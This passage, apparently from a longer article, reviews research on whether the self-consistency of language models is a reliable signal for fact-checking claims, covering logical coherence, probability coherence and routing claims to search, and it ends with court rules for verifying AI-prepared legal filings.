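Suppose someone writes that her great-grandmother attended one of Curie's lectures in 1910. No sample about Curie will mention this, so the prompt variant gives the claim a score of 1, whether it is invented or is true and documented in a local archive.

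A checker can instead ask the model several times whether the claim is true. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) gives a model each scientific claim and its evidence three times and reports how often all three verdicts match. Every claim in that study is false or misleading, so a model that always accepted them would get a perfect consistency score despite being wrong every time.

Self-checking can also fail on claims about recent events, whoever wrote them. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) note in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* that models may lack recent facts. Suppose a country elected a new president last week and a model's training ended a year ago. If all 20 samples name the former president, the true claim about the new one gets the worst possible score and the outdated claim gets the best. Correcting this requires a current source, such as a news report, rather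 than more samples.

Giving the model a search tool would help, but the samples may then all draw on the same web pages. Their agreement would partly measure whether those pages agree, which the user could check just as well by reading them.

### Negated and combined claims

A fact-checker should reach compatible verdicts on related claims. Ghosh and colleagues test this with claims that are negated or joined by "and" or "or". If v(p) is the model's verdict on claim p, a coherent model follows these rules:

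v(not p) = not v(p)

v(p and q) = v(p) and v(q)

v(p or q) = v(p) or v(q)

For example, a logically consistent model that accepts "Curie shared the 1903 physics prize" and rejects "Curie won the 1908 chemistry prize" must also reject the two claims joined by "and" but accept them joined by "or". The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often broke these logical rules, while GPT-4o was much more coherent.

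As with self-contradiction tests, breaking a rule reveals an error, but a model can follow all the rules and still give false verdicts. For example, a model that rejects the true claim about 1903 and accepts its negation is consistent, even though both verdicts are wrong.

Newer checkers often return a probability, which allows a finer test. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took 160 items, each with exactly one of three possible labels, such as entailment, neutral and contradiction. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. For each label, the two probabilities should add up to 1.

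| System | Average distance from 1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 0.064 | 32 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 57 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first token | 0.293 | about 200 of 480 pairs |

With token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. A system that flags claims below 0.5 would have rejected both claims in each pair. This is partly due to how the probability is obtained, since the same model did much better when it wrote its probabilities out. Jev was more coherent on average, but when Li, He and Li asked it about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14. They also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, so this incoherence depends heavily on the model.

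*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that logical tests are also limited because a conclusion can follow from true premises and still mislead people. If Curie shared the prize in 1903, then the sentence "Curie shared the prize in 1903 or 1908" is also true. A logic-based checker would pass that sentence, but most readers would conclude from it that nobody knows the year.

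### Writing and judging with the same concept

Many systems have a model check its own work, which assumes that the model applies a concept the same way when it judges as when it writes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, ICML 2026) tests this assumption on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers its own question. In others, it writes an example of a concept, or an argument with a deliberate flaw, and then judges what it wrote.

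The score measures how often the judgement matches the instruction, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the models, it was 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples of a concept, but 0.60 when they judged lists of examples. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line at a football stadium, listed its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them.

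Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Each of the 440 data points paired one model with one medical concept. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that models with higher consistency scores reproduced more of the mistakes. They estimated that a model with a score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

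The study is observational and found the relationship across only ten models, so it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not significantly more or less prone to mistakes (p = 0.66). A user therefore can't use one model's scores to predict which of its answers are unsafe.

One of the 12 tests also accounts for much of the association. It measures whether a model will write an answer with an incomplete justification and then endorse it. A similar mistake is common in the medical collection, where advice may be broadly correct but leave out when to seek urgent care, so the test may partly measure tolerance for incomplete answers. A model that tends to approve whatever it is shown would also look consistent on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency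 from consistency.

Even with these doubts, the study gives no support to choosing a model for medical work because it agrees with itself.

### Choosing which claims to search

Consistency scores may be more useful for choosing which claims to check than for deciding whether they are true. In a set of 1,000 claims, 5% of them false, the detector from the base-rate table flags 135, of which 40 are false. Checking only the flagged claims takes 865 fewer searches than checking them all, but leaves ten false claims undetected. If the model repeats those ten errors in every sample, lowering the threshold will do little to find them.

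Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, built a system of this kind. It first asks a model whether the claim is true. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". The system then asks for explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, and others on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model compares them:

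consistency = 1 − average probability that the two kinds of explanation contradict each other

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without a search |
| High | Low | Searches for the points on which the explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Asks the model what it is missing and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly, revising its queries |

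For the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer will name Canberra under both assumptions, so its explanations agree. But vague explanations also count as consistent by this formula, because they rarely contradict each other. The certainty score is 1 whenever the two most likely tokens mean the same thing. If "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, the score is 1, although the total probabilities of the two verdicts differ by only 0.10.

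Wang and colleagues compared the system with four others, including SAFE and FIRE, which searches only when a model's stated confidence is low. The table shows F1 scores on false claims with GPT-4o.

| System | SciFact | FELM | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FIRE | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Certainty and consistency | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The gains are modest, and the evidence that each group of claims gets the right kind of search is mixed. When certainty was high and consistency low, searching for the conflicting points beat repeated searching on all three datasets. When certainty was low and consistency high, repeated searching worked better on all three according to the paper's text, but on only one according to its table.

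The combined score is also too rough to identify claims that meet a strict threshold, such as a 2% chance of being false. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, it differed from the model's actual accuracy by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 23.5 points for the model's stated confidence. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't return.

These are benchmark results for claims with known labels. To learn whether such a system is safe in daily use, its operators would have to take a random sample of the claims it answered without searching, search for evidence on each, and count the errors. Otherwise they would miss those the model makes confidently and consistently.

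Courts are moving towards requiring full checks of filings prepared with AI. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. In September, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a person must verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Under the proposed rule, a lawyer could use consistency scores to decide which citations to check first, but would still have to check them all.
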